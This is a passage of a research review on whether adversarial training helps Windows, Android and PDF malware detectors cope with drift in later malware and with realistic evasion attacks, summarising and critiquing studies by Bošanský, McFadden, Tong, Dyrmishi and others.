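Each week's or month's files were split into 70% for training, 20% for choosing the best version of a detector and its threshold, and 10% for testing. The upper-bound detector also trains on the training files from the test period, but the split keeps these separate from the files used to test it.

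### Attacks on the numbers, not on the programs

Bošanský and colleagues hardened their detectors with two gradient attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). For the features x of a malicious file, a single step uses the gradient ∇ₓℓ, which shows how the detector's loss ℓ changes with each feature:

$$\text{FGSM:}\quad x' = \Pi\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{PGD:}\quad x' = \Pi\big(x + \varepsilon\,\nabla_x \ell\big)$$

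The function Π replaces impossible values, such as a negative byte count, with possible ones. For FGSM, ε was 0.1 or 1, depending on the collection. Every feature had a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, so a single step with ε = 1 shifts each feature by one standard deviation. Both attacks operate in feature space.

Their PGD takes steps proportional to the gradient, whereas the usual version takes steps of a fixed size. The gradient is tiny when the detector is already confident, so many files hardly change. The experimenters could also repeat either step several times.

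The attacks altered only malware. Each training batch contained the original malicious files, an equal number of altered copies, and each harmless file twice to keep the two classes balanced. Every detector was a neural network with ten hidden layers, and each setting ran at least three times from different random starting points.

### Little effect on the next period's files

Against the simulated attacks, FGSM training helped at every threshold, while PGD training made a noticeable difference only at thresholds that allowed more false alarms. Bošanský and colleagues think the PGD steps were too small. They tried larger steps, but these always made the detector significantly worse on real files from later periods. Choosing the step size from those results favored adversarial training, because a company can't test on next month's files in advance, but PGD training still came out behind.

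On real files, PGD training did slightly worse than ordinary training in both collections. The largest drop in detection, about 3 percentage points, was on the Avast files from early September. FGSM training raised detection by 1.2 points in two of the EMBER2018 months at a low false-positive rate, but lowered it by about 0.6 points on average at higher rates. Results on the Avast files did not confirm the gain.

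Detectors had more room to improve on EMBER2018 than on the Avast files. At a 1% false-positive rate, the upper-bound detector led the retrained one on EMBER2018 by about 5 points in the first test months and by over 12 in October. On the Avast files, detectors generally caught more than 95% of the malware with one false alarm per thousand harmless files, and the upper bound was only slightly ahead. Over a period as short as a week, most of the malware resembles that of the weeks before.

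The Avast result is therefore ambiguous by itself. Simulated attacks may resemble real future malware poorly, or malware may change so little between weekly retrainings that even realistic simulations would not noticeably improve detection.

### The families that changed most

Bošanský and colleagues repeated the test on the malware families that had drifted most, to separate these explanations. Forecasting cannot help with families that are hard to detect but stable, for instance because their files look much like harmless ones. For each family, they measured how far the features had moved between the training period and each test period, using maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two datasets. They added up these distances and kept the 21 families with the highest totals in each collection. The 21 from Avast included Emotet and Trickbot.

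They also cut the features from 2,381 to the 100 most informative, because generative models take a lot of computation to train. Each batch for the ordinary detector contained 256 harmless and 256 malicious files. Batches for the other three detectors contained 192 of the usual malicious files and 64 from another source. The table gives the average change in the share of malware caught, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary detector. They set all the thresholds to target a false-positive rate of 1%.

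| Source of the 64 extra malicious examples | EMBER2018 | Avast files |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM attacks | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Generative model of past change | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real malware from the test period (upper bound) | +5.9 | +7.0 |

Here a good forecast could have added 6 or 7 points on average, but training on simulated attacks added almost nothing. A lack of room for improvement therefore can't explain why hardening failed. FGSM training had two good weeks in September 2019, with gains of 3.5 and 1.8 points, but its small advantage disappeared at higher false-positive rates. Its F-measure was typically below the ordinary detector's.

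A likely reason is that the gradient points in the direction where the current detector is weakest, and malware authors may have no motive or practical way to change their files in that direction. Brückner and Scheffer's pessimistic spam filter also guarded against changes that nobody made.

### Learning past changes and applying them again

The generative model instead learns from past changes in malware, using one older set of files and one newer set. Nobody knows which older file, if any, each newer one was based on, so the model has to learn the overall change between the two sets.

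A neural network called the generator, G, takes the features z of an older file and outputs altered features G(z). A second network, the discriminator D, receives either the features x of a real newer file or the generator's output, and estimates how likely they are to be real. The two networks form a generative adversarial network, or GAN, with the loss

$$L(G,D) = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_z \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

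Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this number and the generator to lower it. If this works, the generator's output becomes hard to distinguish from the newer malware.

This loss has a loophole. The generator could ignore its input and always output the same convincing newer file, and it would then contain no information about how a particular file changes. Bošanský and colleagues used a design called CycleGAN, which adds a second generator, G_b, that turns newer files back into older ones, with a discriminator of its own. An extra term in the loss measures how badly a round trip distorts a file:

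$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - G(G_b(x))\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_z \lVert z - G_b(G(z))\rVert_1$$

If the forward generator turned every older file into the same newer one, the backward generator could not recover the originals, and this term would be large. The forward generator therefore tends to preserve what distinguishes one file from another while changing what separates the two periods. All the networks also receive the name of the malware family, so the model can learn a different change for each family.

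The experimenters trained one such model for each past period. They ran the malware in the current training window through all the models trained so far and added the resulting forecasts, labeled as malware, to the real training files. For example, if a family's files had gained about ten imported functions between June and July, a model trained on that change might add about ten to an August file to predict September's version. They also ran each file under the names of the other families, to imitate malware writers who borrow another family's techniques. With ten models and 21 family names, one file yields 210 forecasts.

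On the drifting families, using the forecasts closed a little over a fifth of the average gap to the upper bound on EMBER2018 and almost half of it on the Avast files. The forecasts helped in every EMBER2018 month, by up to 3.7 points. On the Avast files, they helped by up to 13 points in a week, and the detector did worse than the ordinary one in only two weeks, by 0.5 and 2 points, both within the standard error. These gains persisted at other false-positive rates, unlike those from FGSM.

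### Reasons to discount the gains

The choice of families makes these figures too optimistic for practical use. Bošanský and colleagues picked the 21 families by comparing training data with test data, but a company can't know in advance which families will change. The test also leaves out stable families, so it doesn't show how much the forecasts would help across all the files a detector receives. The earlier test, which included all the families, suggests that the forecasts would help very little on the full set of Avast files.

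The reduction to 100 features also limits the result. A detector that uses all 2,381 features may already recognize a changed file by a feature that did not change, so the generative model might add less. The generative model might also be harder to train, since it would have to produce over twenty times as many mutually consistent values.

False-positive rates were mostly similar across the methods. In the last Avast test week, however, the detector trained on forecasts had three times the false-positive rate of the ordinary one, so any gain in that week came partly from flagging more files. In the test with all families, the FGSM-trained detector flagged 22% of harmless files in one December week, when the target was 10%.

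There is also no control to show why the generative model may help. It may predict the direction of change, or its varied extra malware may simply make the detector less dependent on details of the training files. A comparison with models trained on two random halves of the same month could tell these explanations apart, because those models would supply variety without any forecast. The FGSM detector is only a partial substitute, since its extra examples vary in unrealistic ways.

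Five of the six authors worked for Avast or its parent company, Gen. That gave them an unusually good supply of dated files, but outsiders can't check the Avast results, which include the largest gains from the generative model. On the public collection, the average gain was 1.3 points. Their finding against adversarial training is easier to trust, because it appears in both collections and a vendor would not obviously benefit from it.

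### Would more realistic attacks have done better?

Bošanský and colleagues changed features rather than programs, so their result could reflect poor simulation. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Bošanský also worked on, supports this suspicion. The researchers hardened a component of a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program does when it runs. An attacker limited to 1,000 feasible changes per report got 73.8% of malware past the ordinary detector and 72.2% past one hardened with gradient attacks. None got past a detector trained on feasible changes. Accuracy on unmodified files rose from 99.0% to 99.1% with either kind of hardening. But the researchers report no split by date, so better protection against a realistic simulated attacker may still leave detection of later malware unchanged.

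A test on newer files suggests the same. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, used malware from 2024 and a detector that reads each file as an image. For each monthly update, they trained the detector on older files plus 500 labeled files from the current month, then tested it on the next month's malware. To cope with drift, the method trains the network to represent old and new files similarly, so that what it learns from the many old labels also applies to the new files.

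They hardened this detector in two ways. One used PGD to make small or large changes to the image. The other used MalGuise, an attack that reroutes function calls through added code without breaking the program. The table shows the average share of unmodified malware caught in the following month.

| Training | Next month's malware caught |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 70.3% |
| PGD, small changes (three variants) | 66.6% to 69.0% |
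| PGD, changes four times as large (three variants) | 57.5% to 60.1% |
| MalGuise on the current month's malware | 70.0% |
| MalGuise on older malware as well | 31.3% |

On average, none of the eight hardened detectors caught more of the next month's malware than the ordinary one. Results varied by several points from month to month, so the small differences may be noise, but the losses from stronger PGD training are too large to be. Bošanský and colleagues saw similar losses when they increased the PGD steps. The MalGuise result matters more for realism. Training on altered programs that still worked cut that attack's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% and did not change detection of real later malware. Each kind of training protected only against the attack it was trained on.

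Differences between the two studies make this an imperfect replication. Li and colleagues replaced original files with attacked versions in training, whereas Bošanský and colleagues added attacked copies to the originals. Replacement probably explains much of the drop to 31.3%, since that detector saw hardly any older malware in its original form. The harmless files also had no dates, so only the malware was ordered by date.

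New malware families may explain why training on even realistic attacks failed to help. In each of the five test months, between 35% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) distinguishes drift caused by new families from drift caused by changes within existing ones. An attack that modifies known malware can at best anticipate changes within families. The same paper cites Bošanský and colleagues as an example of adversarial training used to try to prepare a detector for unknown files, which could give readers the impression that it worked. McFadden and colleagues similarly found that, on Android, adversarial training alone gave only minor protection against drift over three years.

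### A gain when examples are scarce

One experiment did find a benefit on newer files. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) imitated the start of a malware campaign, when a company has very few examples. For each of 57 malware families, he trained the MalConv detector on only five files from that family plus the malware from all the others, then tested it on the family's ten newest files. MalConv missed 60 of the 570 test files, across 23 families.

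For these 23 families, he retrained the last part of the detector with additional examples. Some came from eleven attacks that modify a program file, for example by padding it or enlarging its header. Others came from his own method, which shifts the detector's internal representations of harmless files toward those of the malware family. With his method, detections rose from 510 to 558 of the 570 files. The detector trained on all the attacks did about as well, except on five families.

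Much of this gain may have come from the retrained detector flagging more files overall, as it would with a lower threshold. Retraining raised MalConv's false-positive rate from below 1% to between 1% and 8% with Rullo's method, and to above 10% for three families with the attacks. Bošanský and colleagues compared detectors at equal false-positive rates, but Rullo did not. He also selected the 23 families because MalConv had missed some of their files, so almost any change that made it flag more files would have looked like an improvement.

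The outcome also depended heavily on which attack was used to make the training examples. In the Vflooder family, MalConv originally caught one of the ten newest files. Training on five examples made by enlarging the header raised this to ten, but training on 49 examples made by shifting the file's sections raised it only to four. A company at the start of a campaign would not know which attack to choose.

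Still, hardening is most likely to help when training data is scarce. Brückner and colleagues found that the advantage of their spam filters shrank as the training sample grew, and five files per family is far fewer than Avast's 10,000 malicious files a day. The type of detector may also matter. MalConv reads raw bytes rather than using hand-designed features like EMBER's. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 Windows detectors on files collected five years after the training data and found that most deep networks did well only right after deployment. Detectors with hand-designed features held up better, both over time and under attack.

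## Android malware detectors over three years and against attackers with new tools

The Windows experiments tested detectors a week or a month after training. In an August 2026 preprint, McFadden and colleagues tested seven hardened Android detectors on real malware from up to three years after training. They also tested the same detectors against simulated attacks that used tools the defenders had not trained against.

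Few studies test Android malware detectors both over several years and against attackers with new tools. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) wrote that the value of adversarial training for real-world malware detection was poorly understood, partly because earlier studies had examined factors such as the realism of the attacks in isolation.

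### Area under time

A three-year test produces about 36 monthly scores for each detector. Area under time turns them into one number. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) defined it in the original *TESSERACT* paper, which Kan and colleagues later extended. For N monthly scores f₁, f₂ and so on, the formula is

$$\text{area under time} = \frac{\tfrac12 f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \tfrac12 f_N}{N-1}$$

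The result is an average of the monthly scores in which the first and last months count half. For example, a detector with F1 scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in three successive months has an area under time of 0.5, and so does one with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The measure doesn't distinguish them, although a company that replaces its detector every month should prefer the first and one that can't should probably prefer the second.

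The first TESSERACT study helped make temporal splits standard by showing that random splits could lead a company to choose the wrong detector. The researchers retested three published Android detectors on 129,728 apps, training on 2014 and testing on the following 24 months. MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, had the highest F1 score of the three in the original papers. In the new test, its area under time was only 0.32, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.64 for a neural network that reads Drebin's features. The researchers also released software that enforces the time order and calculates the score, so others could run the same test.

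Drebin did better than the neural network for the first few months but worse over the full two years. On the larger collection described earlier, with four test years, Drebin did better overall. Such rankings evidently depend on which years the researchers choose and how long they test.

### Seven detectors and a simulated attacker

McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. They counted an app as malware if at least two of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged it. To reduce the influence of a lucky year, they trained one set of detectors on apps from 2021 and another on apps from 2022, repeated everything with ten random splits, and averaged the results. Because the data end in 2024, the "three-year" score for the detectors trained on 2022 covers only two later years.

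Two of the seven detectors are linear. One is the support vector machine used in Drebin, and the other is SecSVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker can't change the classification by altering a few features. The third detector is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The other four, DeepDrebin, RAMDA, HCC and DRMD, are neural networks trained in different ways. In the hardening experiments, all seven use the same 10,000 Drebin features.

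The simulated attacker disguises malware by adding pieces of code from harmless apps, which leaves the malware's own functions intact. The attacker has 3,143 such pieces and learns by trial and error which ones to add. The experimenters worked out in advance how each piece changes the features, so they could simulate the attacks without rebuilding every app.

Hardening took 15 rounds. In each round, the experimenters trained a new attacker with full access to the current detector, including its confidence scores. They then added every successful disguise the attacker found during its training to the detector's training data, labeled as malware, and retrained the detector.

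### A lower start and a slower decline

On real, unmodified apps, hardening lowered average F1 in the first test month from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100, but raised average area under time from 26.7 to 29.5.

| Detector | First month, ordinary | First month, hardened | Three years, ordinary | Three years, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 81.7 | 73.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 24.7 | 32.2 |
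| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 23.9 | 28.5 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| Average | 80.4 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 29.5 |

Over three years, four detectors gained and three lost, although the linear support vector machine's loss is small enough to be noise. A large drop in the first month did not predict a poor result later. SecSVM dropped by 17.9 points in the first month but gained 7.5 over three years, while DRMD lost on both measures. The random forest had the best trade-off, losing 1.5 points in the first month and gaining 8.3 over three years.

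All the long-term scores are too low to justify running these detectors unchanged for three years. With 10% malware, a detector that flags every app has an F1 of about 18 on this scale, so an average of 29.5 is not much better than useless. Averaged over the study's three feature sets, the ordinary detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. Some of the missed apps may be borderline cases. When the experimenters labelled an app as malware only if four antivirus engines agreed, the share missed in 2022 fell to 46.9%.

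McFadden and colleagues credit the long-term gain to the variety of disguised malware in the training data, which they think helps detectors recognize new malware as malware changes over time. A simpler explanation is that hardened detectors flag more apps. In runs with detectors trained on 2021 apps, the attacker found about 16,200 new disguises in the first round and about 52,000 over all 15 rounds. If these are averages per detector, and if the apps are spread evenly over the four years, a detector's original training set had about 28,000 apps, including 2,800 malware apps. Hardening would then have raised the share of malware in training from a tenth to about two thirds.

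Pendlebury and colleagues had shown that a detector trained on a larger share of malware catches more of it but raises more false alarms. That trade-off would lower F1 in the first month, when the ordinary detector already works well, and could raise it later, when the ordinary detector misses most malware. The averages in the table fit this pattern, and F1 alone can't rule out that the larger share of malware explains them. Comparing the detectors at equal false-positive rates would test this, as would a control that repeats unmodified malware in training as often as the experimenters added disguised malware.

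A second Android study found that adversarial training usually had little effect on the detection of later malware. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, hardened neural networks for a competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. They trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the test apps came from 2020 to 2022. Most of the hardened networks caught about as much unmodified malware as the ordinary one, with a similar rate of false alarms. Some of the harshest settings, which altered up to 75 or 100 features and reused each batch of examples ten times, reduced the share caught to less than half. But when an attacker could change 25 features, the best setting more than tripled the share of malware caught.

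### Monthly updates

The more useful comparison is with detectors that receive regular updates. Active learning updates a detector using few labels. The experimenters select the apps for which the detector's predictions are least certain, obtain the correct labels, and train the detector on them. McFadden and colleagues did this every month with 400 apps. *DRMD* (2025), the paper behind one of the seven detectors, cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play and that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand. At that rate, labeling 400 apps would take five days.

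The table gives the average area under time for F1 and for attack success. One attacker had full access to a detector while learning, and the other saw only whether a detector flagged an app.

| Method | F1 on real apps | Attack success, full access | Attack success, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening or updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
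| Hardening, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates with fresh attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updates improved the score on real apps by 23.1 points, about eight times as much as hardening did. Once detectors received updates, hardening no longer helped on real later malware. With the same ordinary monthly updates, hardened detectors scored 1.9 points lower than unhardened ones. Adding newly generated attacks to each monthly update produced a score statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary updates. This is consistent with the Windows tests, where hardening showed no clear gain over recent retraining, and with the first-month results, since a company that updates monthly uses each version mainly while it is new.

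Even the updated detectors scored far below the 80.4 of a newly trained one. A company with more labels could probably narrow the gap, but Kan and colleagues also found that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android apps, likewise reports that long-term changes in malware cause problems for drift-adaptation methods. Some research addresses drift more directly, such as *TIF* (2025), which describes a method that looks for stable patterns among malware with similar aims.

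Hardening is much easier to justify as protection against deliberate disguise. Monthly updates alone barely hindered the simulated attackers. When a hardened detector received ordinary updates, attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, because the updates contained no disguised malware to keep it robust while it adjusted to new apps. Adding fresh attacks to each update kept attack success below 1%.

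But the attackers in this test were fixed after the training period, so they could not adapt to a detector that changed later. In another of McFadden and colleagues' experiments, a new attacker with full access learned directly against the hardened detectors and got 9.9% of malware past them, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker. The two figures cover somewhat different test periods, but the difference is large. A malware author who keeps probing an updated detector would probably succeed more often than the table indicates.

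### A second attacker with the same tools

McFadden and colleagues hardened another set of detectors with a greedy attacker. This attacker ranks pieces of code by how much each makes the malware look harmless, then adds them in that order. It chooses from the same pieces as the learned attacker, so the two differ only in how they search.

The experimenters then ran both attackers, with full access, against both sets of detectors. They used only malware from the two years after training that every detector caught when unmodified. The table shows the share of these apps that evaded detection after an attack.

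| Detector | Trained on learned attacks: learned attacker | Trained on learned attacks: greedy attacker | Trained on greedy attacks: learned attacker | Trained on greedy attacks: greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
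| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Average | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Detectors trained on the learned attacker also resisted the greedy one well, which succeeded 16.3% of the time. But the learned attacker succeeded 62.4% of the time against detectors trained on greedy attacks.

McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training attacks. The greedy attacker is deterministic, so given the same detector and malware, it always adds the same pieces in the same order. Each round of hardening therefore covers only a small group of pieces, and another attacker can find combinations that the detector wasn't trained on. The learned attacker makes partly random choices during its training, and the experimenters keep the successful disguises it produces throughout. The detector therefore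 trains on many different disguises of the same malware and must learn to block more than one kind.

The results for the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD support this explanation best. After training on greedy attacks, these detectors stopped most greedy attacks but let through more than three quarters of the learned ones. The two linear detectors are weaker evidence, because greedy training left them about equally vulnerable to both attackers. For the linear support vector machine, greedy training failed completely, even against greedy attacks. That failure alone accounts for much of the average, so the contrast between 16.3% and 62.4% overstates how consistently variety helped. DeepDrebin was fairly robust after either kind of training, while the greedy attacker got about half the malware past HCC after either kind.

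The benefit attributed to the variety of the training examples may also come from their number. The learned attacker produced thousands of disguises in its first round, and a greedy attacker that follows one route per app presumably produced far fewer. To separate the two effects, the experimenters would have to train on equal numbers of examples from each attacker. They also designed the learned attacker themselves, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

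### Attackers with new pieces of code

In that experiment, the defenders had trained against the attackers' whole collection of code. McFadden and colleagues next hardened the detectors using only half of it. They let the attackers start with the same half, then added another tenth of the full collection at a time until the attackers had all of it. They call this growth in the attacker's options "capability drift."

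The learned attacker's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3% against detectors hardened on its own attacks, and from 49.5% to 96.1% against detectors hardened on greedy attacks. Training on the learned attacker's varied attacks was better at every step, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 5.

In the previous experiment, the attacker also had the full collection, but it got only 9.9% of malware past detectors that had trained against all of it. Most of the difference between 9.9% and 91.3% must therefore come from the pieces that were missing from training, rather than from the size of the attacker's collection. The kind of attack was the same, since the missing pieces were also code from harmless apps and the attacker added them to malware in the same way as before.

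A likely reason is that hardening teaches a detector to discount particular signs of harmlessness. If the training attacks keep adding code that uses a certain harmless function, the detector learns to treat that function as weak evidence. It may still count other harmless functions as strong evidence if no training attack added them, and an attacker who obtains code with those functions can exploit this. The two-feature spam filter had the same weakness.

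This is a severe test because the attacker could see the detector's confidence scores and train against it without limit. A real malware author would usually have less information and might need longer to find a successful disguise. The experiment also didn't measure how quickly real authors acquire new tools, but it shows that a low attack success rate can depend almost entirely on the defender having the same tools as the attacker. McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders need to keep adding new attack tools to training, just as they need to keep adding new malware.

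On Windows, Li and colleagues found a similar limit when the attacker made larger changes to a file's image. When they trained their most robust detector on small changes, attacks of that size succeeded 3.2% of the time, and attacks four times as large succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training on the larger changes reduced the success rate of the larger attacks to 12.1%. But, as noted earlier, it also reduced detection of the next month's unmodified malware. A defender who trains against a much stronger attacker may therefore miss more unmodified malware every month, even if that attacker never appears.

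Li and colleagues suggest combining several detectors, each hardened against a different kind of attack, and flagging a file if any of them flags it, so that an attacker would have to fool them all. They have not yet tested this, and they warn that it could increase false alarms.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues built a related system for the Android competition. It runs two neural networks in a fixed sequence, one hardened more strongly than the other. If the first network is confident that an app is malicious, the system accepts that answer; otherwise the app goes to the next stage. An attacker who sees only the final score therefore can't easily tell which network produced it. The system won the competition and, against attacks that changed apps' features, did up to 266% better than the next-best entry while keeping false alarms below 1%. However, the rules limited attackers to changing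 100 features, and competitors could prepare for that limit.

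## Training on unrealistic attacks and testing on realistic ones

Many of the simulated attackers described so far work in feature space, while a real attacker has to alter a working program or a readable message.

Botnet traffic, which comes from computers that criminals control remotely, shows the difference between unrealistic and realistic attacks. Suppose a detector reads how many bytes a computer sent, how many connections it made, and the average number of bytes per connection. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the total bytes must equal the number of connections times the average. If an infected computer made 20 connections averaging 500 bytes, it sent 10,000 bytes. A gradient attack that treats the features separately might lower the total to 9,000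 and raise the connections to 22, but leave the average at 500. Real traffic can't have these three values, because 22 connections averaging 500 bytes add up to 11,000 bytes.

Limits on the size of a change can also be unrealistic. A malware author can easily insert large amounts of code that does nothing, which changes the features a lot. Removing a single JavaScript tag hardly changes the features but may disable the malware.

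Developers use unrealistic attacks mainly because they are faster to generate. On Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 0.002 seconds per example for projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45 seconds for an attack that rewrites the file and checks that it still works. For text, the realistic attacks took only four to five times as long as the unrealistic one.

An impossible training example can still be useful. The min-max objective trains the model to resist every change in the allowed set, including changes that no real file could show. Hardening should therefore carry over if the training attack changes the features a realistic attacker would change, in the same direction and about as far. The experiments below mostly support this condition, but researchers proposed it largely to explain results they already had.

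### Features that a malicious PDF has to keep

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) hardened four support vector machines that detect malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost use structural features, each recording whether the file contains a particular path through its objects. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses metadata and content, such as the file's size and counts of keywords. One version uses the actual values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

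The realistic attack, EvadeML, deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a PDF. It tests each variant in a sandbox, an isolated system that shows whether the file still behaves maliciously, and develops the most promising variants for up to 20 generations. The feature-space attack instead looks for features x that minimize

$$f(x) + \lambda \lVert x - x_M\rVert^2$$

Here f is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look malicious, x_M is the original malicious file's features, and λ sets the size of the penalty for changing them. The experimenters attacked the detector, added the disguised malware to its training data, retrained it, and repeated the process. For comparison, they also hardened detectors on EvadeML itself. The table shows how many of 100 malicious PDFs EvadeML then got past each detector.

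| Detector | No hardening | Trained on feature changes | Trained on feature changes, conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 84 | 38 | 13 | 4 |
| Hidost | 98 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| PDFRate, actual values | 98 | 0 | – | 4 |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Feature-space hardening fully protected PDFRate with actual values, but about a third of the files evaded the two structural detectors. Tong and colleagues closed most of this gap by holding a few "conserved features" fixed during the simulated attack. An attacker can't change these features individually without breaking the malware. One example is the path /OpenAction/JS, where a file can hold a malicious script. SL2013 has 8 conserved features among its 6,087, Hidost has 7 among 961, and the zero-or-not version of PDFRate has 4 among 135.

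The linear formula in the first section suggests why this works, although these detectors aren't linear. Hardening penalizes the weight on each feature in proportion to how far the attacker may move it. If the simulated attacker can delete the script's path and the result still counts as malware, the detector learns to give less weight to evidence that a real attacker has to leave in the file. Keeping the simulated attacker from changing that feature removes the penalty on its weight.

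Statistics alone don't identify conserved features. Tong and colleagues used L1 regularization to cut a linear version of SL2013 to eight features, only three of which were conserved, and EvadeML easily evaded the resulting detector. A feature such as whether the PDF names an author may separate malicious files from benign ones only because malware writers haven't bothered to fill in that field.

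An incomplete list of conserved features can also make a detector easier to evade. When the experimenters fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, an obvious choice for an expert, no files got past SL2013, but 47 got past Hidost, compared with 30 when no features were fixed. A detector also can't rely on conserved features alone, since harmless files share some of them. A version of SL2013 that read only its eight conserved features stopped EvadeML completely, but at a false-positive rate of 4% it missed 11% of unmodified malware.

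These results have two weaknesses. The evasion tests did not set the detectors to equal false-positive rates, so some of the gain may come from flagging more files. Ordinary feature-space hardening reduced detection of unmodified malware at low false-positive rates, and holding the conserved features fixed recovered much of the loss. The experiment also didn't measure whether the feature-space attack and EvadeML changed PDFRate's features in similar ways, so the success of hardening on PDFRate neither supports nor contradicts the condition. Replacing PDFRate's feature values with features that record only whether each value is zero protected it against EvadeML without any hardening.

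### Three kinds of data with different answers

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same question about text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. For each, they trained one classifier on unrealistic attacks and another on an equal number of realistic ones, then tested both on realistic attacks.

The text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, misspells influential words, so "poorly" may become "pKorly". The realistic training attack, TextFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms, so "poorly" may become "faintly". The fairest test used PWWS, another synonym attack, which neither training method included.

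The botnet traffic experiments used neural networks trained on three datasets named after the botnets Neris, Rbot and Virut. The unrealistic attack was PGD. The realistic one, FENCE, changes one feature and then updates the related features to keep them consistent.

The malware experiments used a random forest with 24,222 features. AIMED, the realistic attack, modifies the program file and checks in a sandbox that it still works. The unrealistic attacks were PGD and MoEvA2, a genetic search over features that was run both with and without constraints. The table gives attack success rates.

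| Data | Realistic attack in the test | No hardening | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 87.8% | 80.4% | 72.5% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.1% |
| News topics | PWWS | 67.6% | 60.1% | 54.3% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 15.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 29.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 23.8% | 23.2% to 24.7% | 4.8% |

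On text, training on misspellings gave about a third to just over half of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Using four times as many misspelled examples didn't close the gap. On malware, training on unrealistic attacks had almost no effect, even with four times as many examples. Training on AIMED, a realistic attack, slightly raised accuracy on unmodified files, from 90.6% to 91.2%.

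Whether the misspellings are unrealistic is debatable. A proofreading program caught 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks and only 7.3% of the successful TextFooler ones, but spammers do misspell words on purpose. TextFooler can also change a sentence's meaning, since a "faintly executed comedy" isn't quite the same as a poorly executed one. The text results are better read as a test of whether training on one feasible attack protects against another.

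There is also reason for some caution about the complete success on botnets. FENCE keeps its examples within the constraints on traffic, but like PGD it follows gradients in feature space, and the experimenters gave both the same size limit. No attack in the test altered actual traffic. Zhao's warning that a failed attack is no evidence of robustness applies to a success rate of 0% too. Still, training on PGD examples, none of which satisfied the constraints on real traffic, did protect against examples that satisfied them. PGD training also harmed ordinary detection less than FENCE training did. On Virut, the chance that the detector ranks a random botnet example above a random normal one fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after PGD training and to 71.9% after FENCE training.

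### Direction, size and the features that matter

To explain the different answers, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks made to the same examples. If δ is the unrealistic change and δ′ the realistic one, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\delta\cdot\delta'}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert\delta'\rVert}$$

The first measure equals 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The second measure, aggressiveness, is the distance an attack moves an example divided by the distance to the nearest real example of the class the attack imitates.

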